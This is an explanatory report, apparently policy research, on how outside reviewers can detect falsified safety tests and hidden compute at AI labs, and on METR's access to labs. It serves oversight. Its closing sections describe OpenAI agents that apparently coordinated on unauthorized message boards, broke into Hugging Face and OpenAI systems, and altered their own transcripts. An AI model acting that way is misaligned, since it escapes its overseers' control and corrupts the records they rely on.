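Neither law helps much if the employee tells someone else. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says he knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organizations. He thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

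The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected workers who report such breaches. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel, but she can't count on a European court to stop a Californian employer from firing her.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial danger to the public.

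| What the insider reports | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falsified test that the lab's legally required framework called for, reported to the authorities | Protects safety staff | Protects if it also breaches the AI Act | Protects if it left a substantial danger |
| A broken promise that the lab made only in a blog post, reported to the authorities | Protects only if it created a danger of catastrophe | Usually doesn't protect | Protects if it left a substantial danger |
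| Either of these, told to a journalist | Doesn't protect | Protects in limited cases, such as after the authorities fail to act | Doesn't protect |

An employee who honestly answers a compliance reviewer's questions may have less legal protection than one who writes to the Attorney General, because a private reviewer isn't part of the government and isn't clearly part of the company either. A lab could fix this by naming the reviewer in writing as an official recipient of internal reports. If a lab refuses, the reviewer should say so in the published findings.

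### Tips that are wrong

Some tips will be false. An employee may misread a log, repeat a rumor, or want revenge on a manager, and a large reward could tempt people to report a weak suspicion. Suppose 50 of 1,000 releases contain a falsified result. With no reward, insiders report 30% of those and wrongly report 1% of the sound releases. With a reward, they report 60% of the falsified releases and 5% of the sound ones.

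| | True tips | False tips | Share of tips that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 15 | 9.5 | 61% |
| Reward | 30 | 47.5 | 39% |

These rates are invented, and they deliberately assume that rewards increase unfounded tips, although Dyck and colleagues found no increase in frivolous suits. Even so, the reward doubles the number of falsified results that come to light. Reviewers would have three times as many tips to check, which is manageable if a check takes a few hours and the lab keeps good logs. The type of reward scheme also matters. Someone who sues under the False Claims Act bears costs if the case fails, which discourages weak claims, whereas sending a tip to an agency costs almost nothing.

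The reporter's motive matters less than whether the tip contains something a reviewer can check. "They cheat on the safety tests" gives a reviewer nowhere to start, but "the twelfth test failed on Tuesday at about seven" does. From there, a reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the reporter what they saw themselves, what they heard from others, and who else could know.
2. Work out which record would exist if the tip were true, and choose one that the accused people can't edit.
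3. Request that record as part of a larger batch covering several releases, so that the request doesn't point to the reporter.
4. Look for innocent explanations, such as a crashed run, before interviewing anyone the tip accuses.

If a tip reports a failed run on Tuesday and the log shows none, the reviewer should check whether the log is complete before dismissing the tip. Two reports count as one if both people heard the story from the same colleague. The accused also deserve protection, because a reviewer who names a suspect before checking the records could ruin an innocent person's career and make managers less willing to cooperate next time.

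### Paying for news of hidden computing

A narrower idea is to pay a bounty to anyone who reports computing power that a lab has used without disclosing it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which SB 53 starts to apply, would occupy roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days at typical efficiency. Many people outside the lab would know that the chips were busy, including staff at the data center, the cloud provider and the electricity company. They don't own shares in the lab, and the lab can't fire them. Their tips would be unusually easy to check, because a reviewer could compare them with bills and power records.

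A bounty would need a clear rule about what labs must disclose and to whom. Labs keep many legitimate projects secret from competitors, so the rule should require them to report their computing use in confidence to a regulator or reviewer, and the bounty should go only to people who report to the same body. Otherwise, the bounty would pay people to leak trade secrets. The reward should also shrink over time, because an informant might otherwise let a hidden training run grow in the hope of a larger payment. Data center staff may know that 29,000 chips are running without knowing whether they are training a new model or serving customers, so many honest tips would turn out to be about harmless activity.

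This kind of bounty would work well against a secret training run, but poorly against the falsified test in the running example. A test might use a few chips for an evening, too little for anyone at the power company to notice, and the lab may have disclosed that computing time correctly while lying about the result. To catch the lie, a bounty would have to pay for reports of altered or missing test records. Mostly the lab's own staff could claim it, so it would have to be large enough to offset the shares they might lose.

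## Which records and technical tests are hard to falsify?

A tip may lead a reviewer to the right test, but the record of that test could still be false. In the running example, someone filed an older checkpoint's result under the final checkpoint's name, so the release file shows twelve passes. The reviewer needs evidence that this person couldn't easily have changed. Five questions help to judge any source:

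1. Who creates it?
2. Who holds it?
3. Did it exist before anyone had a reason to hide something?
4. How many other records would a forger have to change to match it?
5. Can the auditor repeat the measurement?

The release file is easy to falsify because staff fill it in after they know the results, the lab holds it, and someone could change it without altering any other record. The job scheduler's entry for a failed test run is better evidence, because software writes it before anyone knows whether the model will fail. Someone who deleted that entry would also have to alter the record of which chips were in use during the run. But the lab holds the scheduler's log too, so a reviewer would still want to rerun the test.

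### Digging up the road

Repeating a measurement can expose false accounts even when every receipt is in order. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied road projects in 608 Indonesian villages in 2003 and 2004. Each village received a government grant to surface a dirt road, and had to report what it spent on each material and on labor. The total had to equal the grant, so anyone who stole money had to cover it with false spending somewhere in the report. Olken's team checked the reports as follows:

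1. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 cm square, at random points in the finished road. They measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel to estimate how much material the village had used.
2. Surveyors collected three to five prices for each material from sources outside the village, and didn't mention the road project until the end of the interview.
3. Workers said what they had earned and which jobs villagers had done unpaid.
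4. Olken compared the resulting estimate of the cost with the village's report, item by item.

On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. To fool the engineers, a village would have had to put more rock in the road, which would have left less money to steal.

Engineers will measure less material in a road than the village paid for even if nobody stole any, because sand blows off trucks and they can't scoop every grain out of a hole. Olken's team built four short test roads with known quantities of material and measured them the same way to learn how much normally disappears. The 24% estimate depends on those four roads, so Olken treats the exact figure with caution.

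In Olken's study of road projects, villages lied about quantities but hardly at all about prices. In villages without extra audits, reported prices were within about 2% of the surveyors' figures, and the whole gap between reported and actual spending came from recorded payments for materials and labor that the villages never bought. Olken's explanation is that anyone can look up the price of gravel, but few people can tell how much of it is in a road. A dishonest lab would presumably do the same, giving the correct release date but falsifying a score on a confidential test.

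The government told 283 of the villages in advance that its own auditors would come. This reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing. The auditors reported problems, mostly procedural, in 90% of the villages they visited. For example, half of the villages hadn't kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, and 17% lacked some receipts. Villages with worse paperwork tended to have more money missing, so untidy files can help an auditor decide where to investigate, though they rarely prove theft.

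### The same shipment in two countries' books

Sometimes an auditor can't repeat a measurement but can find a second record of the same event, made by someone with different motives. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's records of its 1998 exports to China with China's records of the same trade, for 1,663 types of product. An importer who wanted to pay less tax could lie to Chinese customs, but a different authority kept the Hong Kong figures.

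China's import figures and Hong Kong's export figures disagreed even where nobody had cheated, because Chinese customs sometimes counted goods that had only passed through Hong Kong as goods from Hong Kong. For the typical product, China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports, so the average gap would have suggested no evasion. Fisman and Wei instead looked at whether the gap grew with the tax rate, and found that each extra percentage point of tax went with about 3% more evasion, a pattern that clerical errors wouldn't produce.

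Much of the evasion consisted of declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with a lower tax. In 1996, the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types of furniture than for the most lightly taxed similar types. China introduced uniform furniture rates in 1997, and the difference shrank to about 3%.

A reviewer could look for the same pattern at a lab by comparing its test results with those of an outside evaluator. Many mismatches would be harmless, but if they clustered among models close to a danger threshold, and the lab's results nearly always made those models look safer, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

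People also adapt to the records that auditors compare. A follow-up paper, *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2005), found that exporters sent a larger share of goods to China through Hong Kong when the Chinese tariff was higher. The detour had no legal tax advantage, and the researchers think it made evasion easier. In Olken's villages, officials who expected an audit gave more of the road jobs to relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check. A lab under review might similarly move sensitive work to a system that keeps fewer logs.

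### Ranking a lab's evidence

The table applies the five questions to evidence at a typical AI lab, listed from easiest to hardest to falsify. The order is a judgment and could differ between labs, depending on their systems.

| Evidence | Who creates and holds it | Did it exist before a motive to hide? | What else a forger would have to change | Can the auditor repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
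| Signed statements | Managers create them; the lab holds them | Rarely, since managers write them for the review | Nothing | No |
| Policies | Managers; the lab | Usually, but they describe intentions | Earlier copies | No |
| Minutes | Staff; the lab | Sometimes | Attendees' notes | No |
| Tickets and messages | Many employees; the lab or its software supplier | Often | Replies and other people's copies | No |
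| Evaluation logs | Software; the lab | Yes, if the software writes them automatically | Scheduler logs and saved outputs | Yes, with the right checkpoint |
| Code history | Engineers; the lab and many of its computers | Usually | Every later version and other copies | Partly |
| Computing-use accounts | Software; the lab and its suppliers | Usually | Job logs, bills and power records | Partly |
| Cloud and power bills | Suppliers; suppliers and the lab | Yes | The supplier's meters and accounts | Partly |
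| Outside evaluators' own copies | Evaluators; evaluators | Usually | Files at another organization | Yes, if they still have access |
| Repeated evaluations | The auditor; the auditor | The auditor makes a new record | The model that the auditor tests | Yes |

A source can be very hard to falsify and still be useless for a particular question. A power bill is much harder to falsify than a chat message, but the message might show whether a specific test failed, which the bill can't.

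A source's confidentiality is a poor guide to how hard it is to fake. Homewood and colleagues sort sources into four tiers and rate each one's confidentiality. Structural sources, such as organization charts and minutes, describe how a lab intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, describe how it carries out its policies. Operational sources, such as interviews, give a direct view of daily work, and technical sources cover the models and computer systems.

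These ratings class evaluation results and system logs as highly confidential, although the lab makes and holds both. Access to a model through its API, the interface that customers' software uses, is classed as public, yet an auditor can repeat measurements through it as often as they like. Signed statements and inquiries to outside parties are both classed as low in confidentiality. A dishonest manager can produce a false signed statement alone, but could corrupt an outside inquiry only if someone at another organization also lied.

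The ratings measure how sensitive the information is, which matters when a lab decides what to share. But a lab could use them to offer a reviewer very weak evidence. In the "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer sees only structural sources, nearly all written by the lab itself. Adding a few calls to outside evaluators would reveal few secrets and make the reviewer much harder to fool.

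Evidence that a company supplies can also be unreliable without anyone lying. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists examples from studies of online platforms. Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of political polarization, and in other cases companies delivered data late, with errors, or not at all.

### Logs that show later changes

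A lab can make its evaluation logs much harder to alter with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also depends on the entry before it:

hash 2 = hash of (entry 2 + hash 1)

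If someone edits the entry for Tuesday's failed run, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every later entry.

Hashing the log isn't enough by itself, because the lab holds the whole log and could edit an entry, then recalculate every hash that follows. The lab's system therefore has to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, who records when it arrived. The outsider can't read the log from the hash, so the lab gives away no secrets. Suppose a test fails at 7 p.m. and the system sends out a hash at 8 p.m. Anyone who wants to erase the failure has an hour to do it. After that, the edited log won't match the regulator's hash.

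The log proves only that nobody changed an entry later. If an engineer runs the older checkpoint and types in the new one's name, the log will preserve the false name. A run on a machine that isn't connected to the log will leave no entry. The lab can partly fix this by having software calculate the hash of the checkpoint file for each test, so that nobody has to type a name. The lab also needs to prevent the models from writing to the log, since OpenAI's agents reportedly altered their own transcripts in the Hugging Face break-in.

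*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) explains that Git, a widely used tool for tracking code history, identifies each saved version of a program by a hash of its contents. Engineers can also give a version a readable label, such as a release tag, but they can later move or delete the label. A reviewer should therefore record the hash, because the same tag might point to different code a month later.

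Timestamps can also expose selective reporting. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes editing a model directly from building many models and presenting the one that looks best. An auditor who rebuilds the chosen model from the same code and data will get the same model, so rebuilding it can't reveal the selection. The paper suggests that developers register in advance how they will choose a model, and that auditors compare this plan with the code and data. A lab could do the same for safety tests by entering the tests, the number of attempts allowed and the pass mark in the log before testing starts. A reviewer could then question the lab if the plan allowed three attempts and the log shows eight.

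This technology is mature, and web browsers such as Chrome rely on similar public logs to catch fraudulent security certificates. Labs would still have to connect every testing system to the log, and a lab with something to hide would have little reason to connect them all.

### Accounting for the chips

In a computing-use account, a reviewer adds up the computing power a lab had, subtracts the amount used for the work the lab reports, and asks about the rest. For example, a lab with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would have 216 million chip-hours to account for over 90 days.

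| Use | Chip-hours | What the reviewer could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed training | 110 million | Training logs and saved checkpoints |
| Serving customers | 50 million | Customers' bills |
| Research and tests | 35 million | The job scheduler's log |
| Repairs and idle time | 14 million | Maintenance and power records |
| Unexplained | 7 million | |

At typical efficiency, the unexplained 7 million chip-hours would be enough for a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. A run at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would need about 70 million chip-hours, a third of the lab's total, which would be too large a gap to pass off as a rounding error.

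A lab that wanted to hide such a run would more likely record it under another heading, as Chinese importers did with furniture. The reviewer should therefore check each heading separately. If the lab attributes 50 million chip-hours to customers, its bills to those customers should add up to roughly that much use.

Some computing time will go missing for innocent reasons, such as crashed jobs and half-used machines. To learn how much is normal, a reviewer could run a few jobs of known size and see how much of their computing time appears in the accounts, as Olken did with his test roads. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether an unexplained 3% is suspicious.

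Records from suppliers make the account more trustworthy. A cloud company wants payment for every hour, so it has no obvious reason to understate a lab's use. But some cloud companies also own shares in the labs they supply, which makes them less independent. A lab that runs its own data centers has no cloud bill for them, so the reviewer would have to use electricity records, which don't show whether the power went to training or to serving customers. The reviewer also has to know about every data center and every supplier, or the account's total will be wrong.

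Records of computing use aren't detailed enough to reveal a falsified test, and they can't yet rule out deception even about training. Of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues define, only the highest provides confidence that no serious deception took place, and it isn't yet feasible.

### Running the tests again

The most direct way to check a test result is to run the test again. The reviewer picks a sample of results, loads the checkpoint that supposedly produced each one, reruns the tests, and compares the new results with the old.

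A model can give different outputs for the same input, even with random choice turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model the same input 1,000 times under this setting and got 80 different outputs. The computer rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests it handles at once, and one changed word can alter everything after it.

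The simplest way to check a reported score is to rerun the test and compare the results, allowing for chance. Suppose a lab reports that a model completed 30 of 200 dangerous tasks. A rerun that gives 36 is no cause for concern, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. Chance would produce a gap as large as 30 to 50 only about 1% of the time, so a rerun that gives 50 is suspicious. But a reviewer who reran 144 honest results would expect one or two gaps that large, so a single one is only a reason to investigate further.

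Karvonen and colleagues developed a more sensitive method that checks the recorded text itself. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It scores every possible next token, adds random noise, and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the lab has saved the seed, the reviewer can recreate the same noise and do the following:

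1. Give the model the recorded question and answer.
2. At each point in the answer, work out which token the model would have picked.
3. Where the recorded token is different, measure how far behind it was.
4. Compare the average shortfall with the range that honest runs produce on trusted machines.

In experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish an honest provider from one that had compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely to save money. Checking also takes less computing time than generating the text again, because the model can process a whole recorded answer at once.

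Comparing the filed answers with the final checkpoint could expose the falsified result in the running example, even if the reviewer had no other evidence. If the answers came from an older checkpoint, they should match the final one less well than an accurate record would. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, so researchers still need to establish how well it separates two checkpoints only a few days of training apart. Small differences are also harder to detect when the lab and the reviewer use different kinds of chip.

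The method needs the saved seed, the model's weights and a copy of the software that the reviewer trusts. The code is public, but to test a closed model the reviewer would have to work inside the lab. The lab would also supply the checkpoint, so the reviewer needs its hash from a log or an outside evaluator to check that it is the right one.

A cryptographic proof could in principle show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights, but this takes far too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues report estimates for one such system that add up to about 41 days for a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model.

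### Is the released model the tested one?

A reviewer who has confirmed every test result still has to check that the lab released the model it tested. The product's name doesn't prove that it did. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit can measure only the outputs returned under one model name on one date, and that the result stops being true when the provider changes the model behind that name.

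Ristea and Mavroudis studied a field that OpenAI attaches to its answers to identify the system version that produced them. They made 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names, including those with a fixed date, consistently referred to one version. A provider's own label therefore can't be used to tie a released model to a test. The changes don't suggest deception, since providers routinely update their software and filters.

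Outsiders can compare behavior instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for companies that serve copies of openly available models. The tester sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the company's API and to a reference copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates:

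distance = average similarity within the API's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the API answers and the reference answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers within a set do, so the distance should be close to zero. If answers within each set match at 6 positions on average, but answers from different sets match at only 5, the distance is 6 + 6 − (2 × 5) = 2. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time.

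Gao and colleagues developed a test that had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 served models that differed from the original. Each check cost less than a dollar.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got much worse results. In their experiments with smaller models, the same test detected compression less than 20% of the time. They concluded that tests based only on text are weak against subtle changes and against providers who adapt to the test.

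*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to check whether an API is running the same model as a reference copy. The tester sends each prompt to the API once, generates about 100 answers to it from the reference copy, and ranks the API's answer among them. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to take any rank. Sending each prompt only once makes the test look more like ordinary use.

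Both tests have trouble with honest variation. A company may serve the right model with a different randomness setting or add hidden instructions, and either will change the text. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such changes from substitution. A changed setting makes all the answers slightly more or less likely under the claimed model, while a substitute that handles some requests produces a few answers that are very unlikely under that model, whatever the setting. The test adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely.

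Mei and colleagues tried the new test on 26 honest services, and it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of the checks on any one service. With 200 answers, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a service that used another model for 10% of requests in 13 of 16 setups. On short answers, the two older tests caught none of these substitutions, though Mei and colleagues had adapted those tests themselves and made them accept the same honest variation. The table shows results for a service that claimed to offer Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open model, and gave answers of ordinary length.

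| Model that answered 10% of requests | Chance of detection with 200 requests | With 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the most relevant to a lab that tests one checkpoint and releases another. The previous release was almost undetectable on the developer's platform even when it answered a quarter of the requests. Two checkpoints of the same model may be more alike than two releases. But a lab that released the wrong checkpoint would probably use it for every request, which should make detection easier, though these experiments don't show by how much.

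All three tests also need a reference copy of the claimed model. Anyone can download Llama or Qwen, but only the lab has the weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. An outside evaluator can instead record how the model behaves during testing and compare the released version with that record. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this with single-token prompts and answers, but the method needs token probabilities, which many APIs don't provide.

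Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly torn between two first tokens, because the slightest change to the model can tip the balance:

1. Send many very short prompts to the model three times each, with the randomness setting at its lowest.
2. Keep five prompts that produced more than one answer.
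3. Ask each of them 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
4. Later, ask each of them three more times and compare.

In controlled experiments, the method could often detect a single step of extra training. Checking a typical cheap model every hour costs roughly 50 cents a year, about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods with the same access. The method detected lasting changes in eight of 53 commercial services monitored for 23 days. One company confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected a model's name to an entirely different model.

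An evaluator such as METR could take the first measurements while testing a model before release, then repeat them on launch day. The method is ready to use on most services, though the researchers couldn't find suitable prompts for about a fifth of those they tried. It is so sensitive that a harmless software update can look like a new model, so if the measurements differ, the reviewer should ask the lab what changed and request the logs. Matching results are reassuring but not conclusive, because a lab that knew the prompts could prepare for them.

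### Signatures from the hardware

Hardware attestation could replace this statistical evidence with a signed record. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to resist tampering by the machine's owner. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the lab loads a model, the protected software calculates a hash of the weights, and the chip signs the hash with the key. A reviewer can check the signature using information the manufacturer publishes, then compare the hash with that of the tested checkpoint.

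If the lab ran its safety tests on such machines, every result could carry the signed hash of the model that produced it. A result from the older checkpoint would then carry that checkpoint's hash, and nobody could pass it off as a result for the new one without forging the chip's signature.

Chips with these features are already on sale, and Cai and colleagues note that the chips slow a model down much less than cryptographic proofs would. But the labs themselves have to adopt them. The reviewer also has to trust the manufacturer, and security researchers have found flaws in several generations of this kind of hardware. A lab could still run an unrecorded test on machines that don't take part, since those machines produce no signatures.

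A hash of the weights covers only part of the system customers use, which, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, also includes instructions, filters and routing software. A lab could test a model with strong filters, release the same weights without them, and still produce a valid signature. To prevent this, the signed record would have to include the filters and instructions, and the lab would need to issue a new record each time it changed them.

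## What have outside reviewers been able to check inside AI labs?

Most ways of catching a falsified test require a reviewer with inside access to the lab's logs, checkpoints and staff. A few outside reviewers have now had some of that access. The most detailed public accounts come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These accounts mostly cover how models behave and how dangerous they are, and only briefly address whether a lab followed its own rules.

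### Promised compliance reviews

Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have promised outside reviews of whether they follow their safety frameworks. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to commission a review about once a year, covering the policy's main procedural commitments. In the running example, such a reviewer could ask for all twelve test results and the signature that followed them.

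Neither promise is evidence that a review took place. Unless a lab publishes the findings, outsiders can't tell which commitments the reviewer checked or whether the lab had broken any of them. Labs can also change their promises. Anthropic overhauled its policy in February 2026, so the current version may no longer include the 2024 wording. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that argue how large the risks from its models are, and METR has reviewed parts of them. METR mainly asks whether the argument holds up, so this is closer to an adequacy review than a compliance review.

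Outside reviewers can work faster if a company already has internal auditors, who check its work without reporting to the managers they are checking. Few labs promise to have them. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 0% on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on that measure, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail.

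Lack of know-how doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A lab that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest the gap is so wide because labs can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas researchers are still inventing methods for analyzing AI risk.

### Working from what the lab provides

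When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, it relied mostly on information from Anthropic. According to METR (2026), this included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, but it would have been unlikely to notice if one of the 212 scores had come from an older checkpoint. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final version.

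METR saw more when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic was planning changes to its report, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. This let readers see how METR's opinion had changed during its discussions with Anthropic.

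### Four labs and a silent exit

METR had much broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

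The process had four steps:

1. Each lab let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. It also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each lab.
3. Each lab decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the labs a courtesy draft a week before publication.

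No lab could veto the public report. METR sent out the draft as notice rather than for approval, and made minor edits in response to comments. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit some reports for approval.

However, any lab could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its information in step 3. By then METR would have written its private report, so a lab could in principle have read the findings about itself and then withdrawn. If six labs had started and two had left after bad reports, the public would still have seen a report about four labs. Nothing suggests this happened, but METR acknowledges it didn't design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

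The labs could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it calls subjective. The labs removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those redactions.

METR is unusually open about why it accepted these terms. It depends on good relationships with the labs, and it says this influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and its reluctance to dispute redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices may have done little harm to a study of rogue deployments. They would do more harm in a search for hidden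 deviations, because the first clue may be an unflattering detail that nobody can yet prove.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked with them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account.

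OpenAI only let the team investigate the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the team couldn't examine what happened before or after it. The agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behavior. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

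METR therefore studied the agents' behavior, not OpenAI's compliance with its safety framework. It found, for example, that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Those findings don't show whether anyone at OpenAI skipped a required test or approval.

Within the scope of the review, OpenAI gave the team about 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including their raw reasoning. The AI agents had altered some of these records. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

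METR's team couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask staff for data. It also couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run its analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account. METR's private report quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Over three weeks, METR sent OpenAI six versions of the report. METR corrected errors in response to OpenAI's feedback and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR says that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers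 cannot verify this themselves, though METR had seen the original material.

### Three in fifteen, then ninety-nine in a hundred

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the team about 80 selected transcripts and part of the message board. The team asked for more and received another 200 or so transcripts. Late on the last day, it also received all 1.2 million entries from the board. OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This kind of search is good at finding activity investigators already know about but can miss other activity.

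The team told OpenAI that it couldn't draw confident conclusions from this material, and on 3 August it proposed a wider search. OpenAI said that collecting everything would take too much extra time and chose to continue with the existing data. METR accepted this on the condition that it could describe what might be missing.

The team then measured how much was missing with a completeness test, working back from the message board to the transcripts:

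1. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out fragments of files.
2. It searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each message.
3. It identified 15 of the 100 messages as relating to the attack on Hugging Face.
4. It counted how many of those 15 had an author in the transcripts, and found only three.

This suggested that the transcripts covered about 20% of the attack. With only 15 messages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%, so the team was probably missing most of the activity. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and identified who wrote six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the team had transcripts of roughly 30% of the activity.

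OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching the relevant test runs for the message board's address, a simple rule that METR could describe and assess. METR repeated its test with 100 new messages.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result of tracing messages |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then 285 | Not yet tested |
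| 5–6 August | About 285 | Authors found for 3 of 15 messages about the attack; OpenAI later found 6 |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Authors found for 99 of 100 messages of all kinds |

For 93 of the 100 messages, METR found the exact action that produced the message. For another six, it found the likely author but not the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. With one failure in 100, METR could be 95% confident that agents outside its dataset had written no more than about 5% of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board.

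The wider dataset changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The team could see which agents had written and read each message, and used this to reconstruct how the agents' large joint projects had developed. Greenblatt said the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit.

The test still depended on OpenAI's honesty, since the company supplied both the message board and the transcripts. It could expose a poor selection of transcripts, but it would miss an agent whose records had been removed from both sources, or one that had never used the board. METR's scans suggested that only a small minority of the relevant communication took place outside the board.

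Another weakness was that METR had to use OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, including the tracing, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found several errors in the model's work and expects that it missed others. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but wasn't confident it would have noticed. A researcher can check a claimed match by opening the transcript, but the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check that way in six days.

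### The company chose the investigators

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) praise OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that it "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Three people had six days to examine more than a million entries, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. METR's account supports some of this criticism. The team ran twelve automated searches over the full set of transcripts but didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them.

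Jackson and Ford also list warnings that OpenAI missed. An internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May. Another team found related evidence on 27 June, and an outage on the board triggered a security incident on 5 July, six days before the main attack. These dates are relevant to whether OpenAI's monitoring worked as promised, which is also part of California's lawsuit. The outside reviewers couldn't assess that, even for warnings from the period they reviewed, because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

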